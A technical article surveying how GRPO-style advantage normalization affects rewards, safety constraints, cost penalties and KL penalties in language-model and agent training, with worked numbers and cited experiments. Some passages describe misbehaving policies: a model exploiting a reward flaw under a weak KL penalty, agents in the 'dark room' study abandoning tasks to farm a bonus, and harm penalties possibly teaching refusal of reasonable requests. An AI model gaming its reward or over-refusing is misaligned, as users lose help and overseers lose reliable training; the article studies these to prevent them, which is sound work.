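Dividing a signal by its standard deviation makes sense if the deviation mostly reflects noise or an arbitrary scale, but less sense if the signal varies more because more is at stake.

Ichihara and colleagues show how strongly the more variable reward dominates the advantage when GRPO adds rewards before normalizing. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and the advantage is σ_i / σ_S, which equals the effective multiplier when every weight is set to 1. Two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98 with the advantage. Normalizing each reward separately before adding them makes both correlations 0.71.

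In the simplest experiment comparing GRPO with MO-GRPO, the policy chooses among 50 actions. Three rewards reflect the same underlying quality of an action and differ only in their noise, which has standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO improved the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three.

In a translation experiment, the rewards varied by different amounts because of the reward models' scales. Ichihara and colleagues trained language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. With a Llama model of 3 billion parameters, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the GRPO-trained model rewrote the sentence in simple English instead of translating it. MO-GRPO raised both scores slightly, readability to 0.69 and accuracy to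 0.66. A language-model judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the starting model's in 68.8 per cent of cases, compared with 35.6 per cent for GRPO's. MO-GRPO also had the highest win rate with the two other models they tested on Japanese.

Subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the written trade-off for every prompt, but Liu and colleagues found that this can fail badly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. The table gives averages over five runs.

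| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Within each group, GRPO's updates point in the same direction whether or not it divides advantages by the standard deviation. The gap between 76 per cent and zero must therefore come from how this division scales groups relative to one another. It probably boosts groups in which only the format varies. Without that boost, the correctness reward dominates because its range is six times as wide. Preserving the written weights helps little if they were badly chosen.

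Liu and colleagues explain GDPO's benefit differently. They point out that GRPO gives the same advantages to a pair of responses with total rewards of 0 and 1 as to a pair with 0 and 2, although the better response in the second pair meets both goals. GDPO gives the second pair advantages twice as large. This is again a difference in scale between groups, not in direction within a group. In another of their examples, two responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. GRPO's advantages are zero because all the totals are equal, and the paper states that GDPO's are not. But with equal weights, GDPO's two standardized rewards are opposites for each response, so its advantages are also zero.

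One compromise is to divide each signal by its standard deviation across the whole batch. This would keep the signals on similar scales and apply the same trade-off to every prompt. None of these experiments tests this approach for a constraint in GRPO.

### Does changing the weight change the model?

GDPO's experiments on maths show that a weight can have little effect even when nothing cancels it. Liu and colleagues rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a maths competition, by at most 1.3 percentage points with either GRPO or GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly raised that share. Staying within the limit was much easier than solving the problems, so half the weight was still enough to enforce it.

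Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct made control more predictable. Lowering the reward's weight then steadily increased the share of overlong answers. At the full weight, adding this condition raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent and its share of overlong answers from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 per cent and overlong answers from 2.1 to 29.2 per cent.

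Girgis and colleagues test multipliers directly in three settings.

In the gridworld task, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid to reach a goal, and a fifth of the squares are lava. Its battery also runs down, so it must stop to recharge. Stepping on lava incurs one cost and letting the battery fall below 10 per cent incurs another, each with a limit of 0.01. The policy trained for 512,000 episodes, in groups of eight, with five random seeds.

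When the trainer combined the advantages before normalizing them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, even though the learned multipliers were small. The effective multipliers were larger and much noisier. When the trainer normalized first, the violation rates rose towards their limits, and learning was more stable across seeds. Combining first had enforced the constraints more strictly than the limits required.

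A test with fixed weights points to the same problem. When the trainer combined the reward and penalty before normalizing, a lava weight of 0.01 reduced lava visits almost to their minimum. When it normalized each separately before combining them, visits fell gradually as the weight increased. The likely cause is groups in which every episode earns the same reward, where normalizing the combined total scales even a tiny penalty to full strength. A Lagrangian method can't correct this by lowering the multiplier, because the normalized penalty in those groups stays the same until the multiplier reaches zero.

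Girgis and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's path on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded traffic scenes, with a group size of 16. The reward covered progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid at-fault collisions, stay within the drivable area and keep to the correct driving direction, each at least 99 per cent of the time.

The hardest constraint was staying within the drivable area, which the model did in 78.9 per cent of test scenes before reinforcement learning. The table shows the rate afterwards.

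| Weights | Combine first | Normalize first |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, drivable area equal to reward | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Fixed, drivable area 16 times reward | 64.3% | 76.5% |
| Learned multipliers | 88.7% | 92.8% |

The fixed weights are the clearest test of whether normalization cancels a weight. Making the constraint's weight 16 times the reward's, instead of equal to it, raised compliance by 10.4 percentage points when the trainer normalized the advantages before combining them, and by 1.8 points when it combined them first. The weights on the other two constraints also changed, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. In the benchmark's harder scenes, which start the car from a disturbed position, compliance rose by 2.6 points with normalizing first and fell by 0.1 points with combining first.

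With learned multipliers, combining the reward and constraint terms before normalizing under-enforced the limit. The multiplier for the drivable area rose close to its maximum and the reward's weight fell close to zero, but the car's progress score kept rising and compliance stayed below the target. This is the opposite of the gridworld result, but the same mechanism could explain both. In a group where no response breaks a rule, only the reward varies, so normalization scales it back up to full strength however small its weight is.

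Normalizing first gave a lower progress score than combining first (0.796 against 0.868) but a higher overall score (0.774 against 0.743). The overall score counts a scene as zero if the car breaks one of the main rules. PPO-Lagrangian scored 0.737 overall and kept to the drivable area in 89.1 per cent of the scenes. In the harder scenes, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest overall score, at 0.536, compared with 0.516 for normalizing first and 0.436 for combining first.

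Making the rules a condition of the reward worked less well here than in the maths experiments. The model trained with GRPO directly on the overall score reached 0.612, below the starting model's 0.651. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a response provides no learning signal once it breaks a rule.

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems. Training rewarded short answers and treated correctness, format and giving a whole number as constraints. The table shows the share of test problems answered correctly and the training target for each model size.

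| Method | 1.5 billion (target 75%) | 3 billion (target 90%) | 7 billion (target 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRPO, combine first | 64.0% | 75.1% | 73.1% |
| Constrained GRPO, normalize first | 71.2% | 80.2% | 88.7% |
| GDPO | 62.9% | 77.0% | 76.8% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60.4% | 64.2% | 89.1% |

The order of combining and normalizing the signals mattered most for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers averaged 120 tokens when the trainer combined the signals first, 257 when it normalized them first, and 328 with PPO-Lagrangian. A strong model answers many problems correctly every time, so only length varies within those groups of answers, and combining first would push for shorter answers at full strength. GDPO's score shows that normalizing each signal first isn't enough by itself. GDPO does this too, but it has no multiplier that rises when correctness falls below a target.

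The maths result is harder to interpret than the driving result. Girgis and colleagues report that all the thresholds were met on the training problems and describe the drop on the test set as small. If the training claim covers the 7-billion-parameter model that combined first, that model's correctness fell from at least 95 per cent in training to 73.1 per cent in testing. The sensitivity theorem concerns enforcement during training and doesn't explain such a drop.

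They used five seeds in the gridworld but don't say how many they used for driving or maths, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the direction is consistent, as normalizing first gave a higher overall driving score with equal weights, tuned weights and learned multipliers, and more correct maths answers at all three model sizes.

### Hinge penalties can mix two units

P3O adds a measured quantity to the advantages inside its penalty, so normalization can move the point at which the penalty switches on or off. Zhang, Shen and colleagues write the penalty, leaving out ratio clipping, as

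w · max(0, average of r · A_C + (1 − γ)(J_C(μ) − d))

The average estimates how much the cost has changed since the start of the round. The last term is the gap between the measured cost and the limit, converted to the same per-step units. The sum is zero when the policy's estimated cost equals the limit.

P3O also normalizes its advantages. If a programmer divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation σ_C but leaves the gap as printed, the penalty adds a number in standard deviations to a number in raw cost. The penalty then switches off when the cost has changed by −σ_C times the gap. The table shows the effect for a gap of 0.1.

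| Deviation of the cost advantages | Reduction at which the penalty stops | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | None |
| 5 | 0.50 | Five times too late |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | Five times too early |

A large standard deviation can also be unsafe. With σ_C = 5, a long enough round would take the policy from 0.1 above the limit to 0.4 below it. In the next round, the penalty would stay off until the cost had risen by 2.0, to 1.6 above the limit. Ratio clipping and small steps would normally stop the policy well before that, but the error still encourages swings. With σ_C = 0.2, each round closes only a fifth of the gap, so the policy approaches the limit slowly.

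Dividing the gap by σ_C as well corrects the switching point, so normalization changes only the slope of the penalty. If the trainer also divides the reward advantages by σ_R, a weight of w acts like wσ_R / σ_C in raw units, and this must exceed λ*, the multiplier at the constrained optimum. With P3O's weight of 20 and λ* = 2, as in the earlier example, the penalty is strong enough if σ_C is less than ten times σ_R.

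An ordinary Lagrangian method avoids the mismatch because it uses the gap only to update the multiplier and never adds it to the advantages.

### How constrained-RL libraries scale cost

Zhang, Shen and colleagues built P3O on OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents, an early code base for comparing safe reinforcement learning methods. Their equations don't rescale the gap, so anyone who reimplements P3O needs to check how the surrounding code processes the cost advantages.

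OmniSafe subtracts the mean from the reward advantages and divides them by their standard deviation, but it only subtracts the mean from the cost advantages. The code's comments are misleading because they describe the same standardization for both. Leaving the cost advantages in raw units is useful for methods such as CPO, which compare the cost gradient directly with the measured excess over the cost limit.

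In OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian, this choice means a multiplier of λ weights raw cost by λσ_R. If the spread of the reward advantages doubles during training, the same multiplier weights cost twice as heavily. But OmniSafe calculates σ_R over the whole batch, so the trade-off doesn't vary from one situation to another within a batch, as it does with GRPO's group deviations.

OmniSafe's version of P3O therefore avoids the mismatch between standard deviations and raw cost, but it introduces another by adding the average cost advantage per step to the cost gap for a whole episode without multiplying the gap by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, an episode cost of 1 above the limit should contribute 0.01 to the penalty's switching condition, but the code adds 1. The average cost advantage must therefore be about a hundred times more negative before the penalty switches off. In most rounds, the penalty will stay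 on if the last measured cost was above the limit and stay off if it was below. Unlike the published method, the code also leaves the probability ratio in the cost term unclipped.

SafePO, OmniSafe's companion library, has a separate setting that normalizes costs before the trainer computes advantages. Its documented example normalizes only the observations and updates the multiplier from the total cost of an episode, with a limit of 25. With cost normalization on, that limit would represent the same amount of harm only if the total still used raw costs.

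## What happens to rare violations and small penalties inside a group?

Dividing by a group's own standard deviation puts every group on the same scale, so a single grave violation is treated the same as a single trivial one. When nothing else in the group varies, even a tiny penalty or bonus is scaled up to full strength. If every response has the same penalty, subtracting the mean leaves zero, so the constraint contributes no gradient.

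### A grave violation looks like a trivial one

Suppose one of G responses has a cost of c and the others have none. The mean cost is c/G and the standard deviation is c√(G − 1)/G, so the violating response has a normalized cost of

(c − c/G) / (c√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

The severity c cancels, so in a group of eight with one violation, the violating response gets 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, whether the violation was a rude remark or instructions for making a poison. Some trainers calculate the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which changes 2.65 to 2.47, but c still cancels.

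If the trainer combines reward and cost before normalizing, the penalty for a more severe violation levels off, just as it does with a high multiplier. Suppose four of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, one of the four successes is harmful, and the multiplier is 1. The harmful response has an advantage of −0.77 at a cost of 1, −2.62 at a cost of 10, and −2.65 at a cost of 100. A severe violation also weakens the reward signal. The gap in advantage between a harmless success and a harmless failure falls from 2.07 at a cost of 1 to 0.03 at a cost of 100.

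Severity still matters when violations of different severity fall in the same group. With costs of 10, 1 and six zeros, the normalized costs are 2.63, −0.11 and −0.42. The minor violation's cost is slightly below the group mean, so the cost term mildly encourages it. Subtracting the mean causes this, so it would happen even without dividing by the standard deviation.

The division does have one advantage for safety, which is that it strengthens the push against rare violations. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derive the exact GRPO update for a signal that is either 0 or 1. If k of G responses score 1, the update is

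σ · (average gradient of the 1s − average gradient of the 0s), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each gradient is of a response's log-probability, and for a cost the trainer moves in the opposite direction. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the factor from σ² to σ. This raises it from 0.11 to 0.33 when one response in eight is a violation, and from 0.25 to 0.5 when four are. The gain grows with group size. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts it at nearly 3 times for a group of eight and up to 10 times for groups of 64 to 128.

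In very large groups, this changes what the cost term minimizes. A small reduction in a prompt's violation rate p gets a weight proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 when the rate is 1 per cent and 2 when it is 50 per cent. In groups of eight, these weights are only about 2.6 and 1.9, because most groups contain no violation when the rate is 1 per cent.

### Groups with no variation

If every response in a group violates a rule equally, or none does, every cost equals the mean and every normalized cost is zero. Raising the multiplier has no effect on that group. The chance of such a group is

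p^G + (1 − p)^G

At a violation rate of 1 per cent, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no violations, and at 99 per cent the same share contain only violations, so an almost universal harmful behaviour produces as little signal as a very rare one. A Lagrangian method keeps raising the multiplier because the raw cost is still high, but the multiplier acts only through the few mixed groups.

Bay and Yearick estimate how common uniform groups are in maths training, using the rates at which an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 215,608 problems. The answers would be all correct or all incorrect in 44 per cent of groups of eight and 17 per cent of groups of 64. On 11 per cent of the problems, the model had succeeded in either all 64 attempts or none, so larger groups would do little for those.

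Removing the division does not help here because subtracting the mean has already removed the signal. However, these groups without a signal do not by themselves bias the cost gradient. With the mean subtracted and no division, the average over many groups is (G − 1)/G times the true gradient. The signal arrives in occasional bursts, which matters when gradient clipping limits each burst.

One popular remedy, used in the GRPO variant DAPO, is to drop groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and sample more prompts to replace them. This could discard safety information. If a trainer checks only the task reward, it will drop a group in which all eight responses solve the task but one does so harmfully. A trainer with a cost signal should keep any group in which either the task reward or the cost varies.

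Learned cost models create the opposite problem, because their scores are almost never exactly equal. Four harmless responses might have costs of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0. Their normalized costs are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, the same as for costs of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the cost model's noise produces a full-strength signal.

### How a tiny bonus took over training

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage this magnification can do. The study trained language-model agents with GRPO on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Success earned a reward of 10 and failure earned 0. At each step the agent also predicted its next observation, and it received a small bonus for any improvement in accuracy since the previous step:

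bonus = λ · (accuracy now − accuracy before)

In this study, λ is a fixed coefficient, not a learned multiplier. The bonuses over an attempt add up to λ times the change in accuracy from first to last. With λ = 0.1, they could change an attempt's total reward by at most 0.1, a hundredth of the reward for success.

Even so, the agents stopped solving tasks at all three model sizes. Their success rate fell to zero at step 30 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, step 85 for the 4-billion model and step 65 for the 8-billion model. Prediction accuracy rose to 100 per cent. A collapsed agent visited an average of 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93 per cent of its actions repeated the previous one. It had learned to make its surroundings predictable by doing almost nothing. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise would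 not just sit in a dark room.

The explanation starts with groups in which every attempt fails. The task reward is then the same for all of them, and only two small terms vary, the bonus and a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions. Write s for an attempt's accumulated change in accuracy and v for its accumulated penalty. Wang proves that if the bonus varies much more than the penalty, the advantage approaches

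(λs − average of λs) / (λσ_s) = (s − average of s) / σ_s

and λ cancels. The result needs three conditions:

- Every attempt in the group fails.
- The spread of the bonus, λσ_s, is much larger than the spread of the penalty.
- λσ_s is also much larger than the constant that the trainer adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, here one millionth.

If the penalty varies much more than the bonus, the advantage depends on v alone, so λ has no effect either. Changing λ changes the update only when the penalty and bonus vary by similar amounts.

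In practice the trainer treated every step as a separate sample and normalized up to 200 of them together (four attempts of up to 50 steps). The small limit on the total bonus gave no protection because the trainer divides by the variation between steps, and the bonuses still vary from step to step although they cancel over an attempt. Pooling also raises the largest possible advantage from 1.5 with four samples to about 14 with 200.

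Wang tested the cancellation with λ set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, and final success rates were 1, 0 and 1 per cent. Reducing λ tenfold made no visible difference. This alone doesn't show that the bonus was responsible, since the advantages would also be independent of λ if the penalty dominated. Changing one part of the training at a time gives better evidence. The table gives success over 140 games for the 4-billion-parameter model.

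| Bonus | Normalization | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Divide by the group's deviation | 0.7% |
| Yes | Subtract the mean only | 52.9% |
| Yes | Divide, but drop groups in which every attempt fails | 40.7% |
| Yes | Normalize the bonus separately, then weight it by λ | 27.9% |
| No | Divide by the group's deviation | 42.9% |
| No | Subtract the mean only | 57.9% |

Removing only the division prevented the collapse, but training without the bonus did at least as well. The fourth row is relevant to constraints because Constrained GRPO also normalizes each signal before weighting it. That order prevented a collapse but left the agent well below its baseline in both runs that used it. The weight limits how much the bonus can contribute, but normalization still magnifies trivial differences in the bonus up to that limit.

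Removing the division after the collapse was too late to help. One collapsed agent trained for another 50 steps without it and failed every attempt, so the task reward gave no gradient.

Wang also proposes a rule for predicting the collapse. It raises an alarm once the policy's entropy has fallen, prediction accuracy has reached 95 per cent, and the average attempt has reached 95 per cent of the maximum length. The thresholds came from four collapsed runs. On 14 other runs, the rule caught all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, and raised one false alarm among the 11 that did not collapse. Entropy alone would have raised false alarms, because it also fell in some runs that were doing well. Three collapses is a small sample, and the rule was never checked against several runs that finished later.

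Most individual variations ran only once, and all the main experiments used one family of models. The failure also appeared in WebShop, a shopping environment with graded scores, where success fell from baselines of 60 and 29 per cent to about 1 per cent. Graded scores rarely make all attempts equal, so the problem can arise whenever the task score varies less than the small term, even without complete failure.

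### What carries over to a safety penalty

The small term that caused the collapse was a bonus for accurate prediction, and the study did not test a penalty for harm. The same algebra applies to any small term, including a harm penalty, but it does not imply a collapse. The invalid-action penalty was in the same pool and went through the same division in every baseline run, and none of those runs collapsed.

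A likely reason is that an agent can avoid invalid actions and still do its task, and the penalty stops varying once the agent avoids them consistently. The prediction bonus kept varying while the agent was learning to be predictable, and the easiest way to earn it was to abandon the task. Wang does not establish exactly what distinguishes terms that cause a collapse from those that do not, because two other prediction-related rewards kept varying without causing one.

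A harm penalty could behave either way. If the model can be both helpful and harmless, the penalty should fade like the one for invalid actions. If refusing is the easiest way to avoid the penalty, full-strength pressure could teach the model to refuse reasonable requests. Once all eight responses to a prompt are refusals, neither reward nor cost varies, so that group can't teach the model to help again. No experiment here tests this directly, but it fits the gridworld result for Constrained GRPO, in which a tiny penalty enforced a rule almost completely.

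Random noise can also hurt training. When Wang replaced the bonus with random values that varied just as much, the success rate in training-time tests fell to 23 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent for the baseline, although it never stayed at zero. A noisy cost model might have a similar effect on prompts where nothing harmful happens.

The early-warning rule does not carry over to a harm penalty, which has no prediction accuracy to track. A more general check would record how much each term contributes to each group's variance, which is possible whenever the trainer receives the terms separately. Wang suggests this check, but the runs did not log the data it requires.

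### The case for dividing

The main argument for the division is that it gives each prompt a suitable step size. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the reward is 0 or 1, the curvature of a problem's expected reward is at most proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model solves the problem. Curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move, so longer steps are safe when curvature is low. The division multiplies the step by 2 at p = 0.5 and by 4.6 at p = 0.05.

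Under their assumptions, dividing by the deviation multiplies the bound on how slowly training converges by

2.5 × the average deviation over problems and updates

The division therefore improves the bound if the average deviation is below 0.4, the value for a problem the model solves 20 or 80 per cent of the time. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the factor ended at 0.47.

The experiments support the theory when problems differ in difficulty. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, training with and without the division looked the same for the first 100 iterations. By iteration 300, training with the division was ahead by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones, but the lead then narrowed. With a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve most of its training problems, the division made no clear difference.

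The proof assumes a single binary reward, one correct answer per problem, a simplified (log-linear) policy, exact gradients and fresh data. It also assumes that updates for different problems don't interfere. Ge and colleagues found that this was nearly true at the start of training but became less so. Their second method doesn't need this assumption, but it also changes how often the trainer selects each problem.

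Two of these assumptions matter most for a constraint. An optimizer can safely ignore the scale of a single reward, but the relative scale of reward and cost sets the trade-off between them. Interference between prompts matters because it lets step sizes affect where training ends up, not just how fast the policy improves on each prompt. For example, an ordinary request and a dubious one can compete because the policy's tendency to open with "Sure" is shared between them.

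Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about safety training in *SafeDiffusion-R1*. They fine-tuned an image generator on both ordinary and unsafe prompts, and argue that rewards on unsafe prompts are larger and more variable, which would cause overcorrection and damage unrelated abilities without normalization. Their training cut the rate of inappropriate images from 48.9 to 18.1 per cent. But they compared different rewards and image samplers without varying the normalization, so their results don't show how much it contributed. Their argument also depends on the assumption that the larger rewards don't reflect more serious harm.

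### Normalizing without losing the scale

The simplest way to preserve differences in severity is to subtract the group's mean without dividing by its standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). In a group of eight, a lone violation with a cost of 1 then has a centred cost of 0.875, and one with a cost of 10 has a centred cost of 8.75. A small penalty coefficient also keeps its small effect when every attempt fails.

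A policy learns more slowly under mean-only normalization when one outcome is rare. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, for 150 steps. On the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, average success reached 99 per cent with division by the standard deviation and 88 per cent without it. Mean-only normalization also depends on well-chosen weights, as GDPO's tool-calling experiment showed.

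Another option is to subtract the group's mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) recommend this combination in *Part I*, a comparison of training techniques for mathematical reasoning. One of the Dark Room runs, which used an algorithm called REINFORCE++, also used a batch-wide standard deviation. It did not collapse and ended at 48 per cent success, compared with 55 per cent for the same algorithm without the bonus.

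| Divisor | Severity of a lone violation | Tiny term in a group where nothing else varies |
|---|---|---|
| Group's deviation, signals combined | Mostly lost | Full strength |
| Group's deviation, each signal separately | Lost | Strength set by its weight, however small its spread |
| Batch's deviation | Kept | Stays small |
| None | Kept | Stays small |

One extreme cost can inflate a batch-wide standard deviation and shrink the normalized costs of other violations. Suppose a batch of 1,024 responses contains ten violations with a cost of 1, each in a different group of eight. The standard deviation is about 0.1, and each violation has a normalized cost of about 9. Adding one violation with a cost of 100 in another group raises the standard deviation to 3.1, and the normalized costs of the other ten fall to about 0.3. The most severe violation should get priority, but the other ten then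 have almost no effect on that update. Capping costs would limit this problem, but it would also treat all violations above the cap alike.

### Constraints checked only at the last step

In long control tasks, the choice of divisor also affects when a constraint counts. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* studies a hybrid vehicle that must finish a 3,605-step drive with its battery charged to within 0.2 percentage points of 55 per cent. Its method, A-GRPO, bases the advantage at each step on the return-to-go, the sum of rewards from that step to the end. The early sums include thousands of rewards, while the last includes only the final reward and the penalty for missing the target.

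If the trainer divides every step by one global deviation σ, the variance of the advantages at step t is

σ_t² / σ²

where σ_t is the deviation across attempts at that step. Suppose the return-to-go shrinks steadily from −230 at the start, close to the values in the study, to about 0 at the end. This trend alone makes σ about 66. Suppose also that half the attempts miss the permitted range by 0.2 percentage points. At the study's settings, each pays a penalty of 1.2, so σ_t at the last step is 0.6. After global normalization, the gap between a hit and a miss is 0.018 at that step. Dividing by σ_t instead makes it 2.

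A-GRPO therefore normalizes each step separately, with a floor under the divisor:

divisor = max( σ_t, c · average |return-to-go| + ν )

where c and ν are small positive constants. The floor keeps advantages from growing without limit when all attempts become nearly identical. It would not necessarily have prevented the Dark Room collapse. When failure earns exactly zero, only the small terms remain in the return, so the average return shrinks along with the bonus and the coefficient can still cancel. Only the constant ν would stop this, and only if it were large compared with the bonus.

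Normalizing each step separately also removes information about how severe a violation is. If one of 48 attempts misses the range and only the penalty varies at the last step, that attempt's normalized cost there is √47 ≈ 6.9, whether the battery ends slightly or far outside the range. A-GRPO restores some of this information by adding ranking terms after normalization. These terms subtract more for a larger miss, up to a cap, and add a fixed bonus of 0.5 for hitting the target.

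Over the last fifth of training, A-GRPO met the battery constraint in an average of 75.4 per cent of attempts (four seeds, standard deviation 6.8 points), and PPO-Lagrangian met it in 27.4 per cent (three seeds, standard deviation 9.7 points). Both were far below A-GRPO's target of 99 per cent.

The whole difference cannot be attributed to the normalization, because A-GRPO also had the ranking terms and an extra adaptive weight on violations, and it used no critic, the network that PPO-Lagrangian trains to predict future rewards. Changing the weight on one ranking term, which favours ending near the centre of the range, moved the result from 51.1 to 75.0 per cent in single-seed runs. The formula shows that per-step normalization strengthens the final step's signal, but none of the ablations restored the global deviation, so the experiment does not show how much the stronger signal improved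 compliance.

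## Does the KL penalty have the strength its coefficient suggests?

The KL penalty is the usual way to limit drift from the reference policy π₀, but its coefficient β is a poor guide to its strength. With the same β, trainers can apply the intended penalty, a much stronger one, none on average, or one that pushes the policy away from the reference, depending on how they estimate the KL and where they put the estimate. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation also changes the penalty's weight.

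### What the coefficient promises

Suppose first that everything works as written, and training reaches the policy that maximizes the average of R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀). That policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(R/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a reward of 0 or 1, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) states the consequence for a prompt on which the reference earns the reward with probability q and the best policy with probability p:

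log-odds of p = log-odds of q + 1/β

Under the best policy, no response is more than e^(1/β) times as likely as under the reference, which is a weak limit at common settings. Suppose the only way to earn the reward on some prompt is to exploit a flaw in the reward, and the reference does this once in a thousand responses. At β = 1, the best policy exploits the flaw 0.27 per cent of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so 96 per cent of the time, and at 0.04, the value Latif and colleagues used, practically always. Training usually stops long before this optimum, so in practice a small β slows drift more than it limits it.

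Resetting the reference weakens the penalty further. Each round can add at most 1/β to the log-odds, so k rounds with the same reward and a fresh reference each time can add k/β, as if the coefficient had been β/k from the start. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a schedule that has the same optimum but keeps the original reference and lowers β to β/i in round i. The schedule beat a fixed β, but resets did better still. According to the paper, this is because a reset keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous round.

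### Three estimators and two placements

Nobody can add up the KL over every possible response, so trainers estimate it from the tokens they sample. Write u = π₀(y | s) / π(y | s) for the reference's probability of a token divided by the current policy's. The three common estimators are

- k1 = −log u
- k2 = ½ (log u)²
- k3 = u − 1 − log u

In the earlier example, the reference policy's probabilities of opening with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the current policy's are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true KL(π ‖ π₀) is 0.0231.

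| Estimator | "Sure" | "Sorry" | "Well" | Average under π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.182 | −0.288 | 0 | 0.0231 |
| k2 | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0 | 0.0224 |
| k3 | 0.016 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.0231 |

k1 is right on average but swings between positive and negative values. k3 is also right on average, is never negative and varies much less, which is why GRPO uses it. k2 is slightly off.

The trainer can put the KL estimate in the reward or in the loss. PPO for language models traditionally subtracts it from the reward, where it is a fixed number for each sampled token. GRPO adds it to the loss, where the software differentiates it with the other terms. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that differentiating an estimate of the KL does not in general give the gradient of the KL, and that several open-source projects make this mistake.

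The reason is that the weights affect the average of an estimate k in two ways. They change the value of k for each token, and they change how often the policy samples that token:

∇(average of k) = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log π

Putting k in the loss produces only the first term, because automatic differentiation doesn't differentiate through the sampling, whereas putting it in the reward produces only the second.

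For k1, the whole gradient is in the second term:

- ∇k1 = ∇log π − ∇log π₀ = ∇log π, because the reference is frozen.
- The average of ∇log π is Σ π · ∇log π = Σ ∇π.
- The probabilities always add up to 1, so Σ ∇π = ∇1 = 0.

k1 in the reward therefore gives the right gradient, while k1 in the loss gives zero on average, whatever the value of β. A logged KL would still look correct, since the estimate itself is fine.

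For k3, neither term alone gives the right gradient. In the loss, k3 gives −Σ π₀ · ∇log π, which is the gradient of KL(π₀ ‖ π), the divergence with the two policies swapped. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also finds that GRPO's penalty acts as this swapped KL where training converges. In the reward, k3 gives the intended gradient minus the gradient of the swapped divergence, and the two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference.

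The errors become large further away. Suppose training has cut "Sorry" from 0.4 to 0.01 and raised "Sure" from 0.5 to 0.89. A working penalty should push "Sorry" back up. The table gives the average push on the logit of "Sorry" (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) at β = 1, next to the training behaviour that *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) reports for four of these set-ups.

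| Estimator and placement | Average push on "Sorry" | Training behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (correct) | +0.042 | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| k2 in the loss | +0.042 | Not tested |
| k3 in the loss | +0.39 | Stable |
| k3 in the reward | −0.35 | Collapse |

The penalty in the last row has the wrong sign. k3 is large for any token whose probability has changed a lot in either direction, so "Sorry" gets a penalty of 35 because it has become rare. A penalty in the reward makes the sampled token less likely, so the refusal becomes even rarer.

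k3 in the loss errs the other way, pulling "Sorry" back nine times as strongly as the intended penalty. For a safety constraint this might sound like good news, because the swapped divergence grows quickly when the policy stops doing something the reference often did. But 99 per cent of the pull comes from the one sample in a hundred that opens with "Sorry", and only about 8 per cent of groups of eight contain one. The rest of the time the pull is almost absent, and when it arrives it is a spike that gradient clipping may cut.

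### What happened in training

Shah and colleagues first checked the algebra on short binary sequences, where they could calculate the true gradient. All the estimators had the right average value, but only k1 in the reward had little bias in its gradient. The gradient was most biased with k3 in the reward.

They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 and five responses sampled per problem. They used each batch for only one update, so the policy that generated the responses was the same as the policy being updated.

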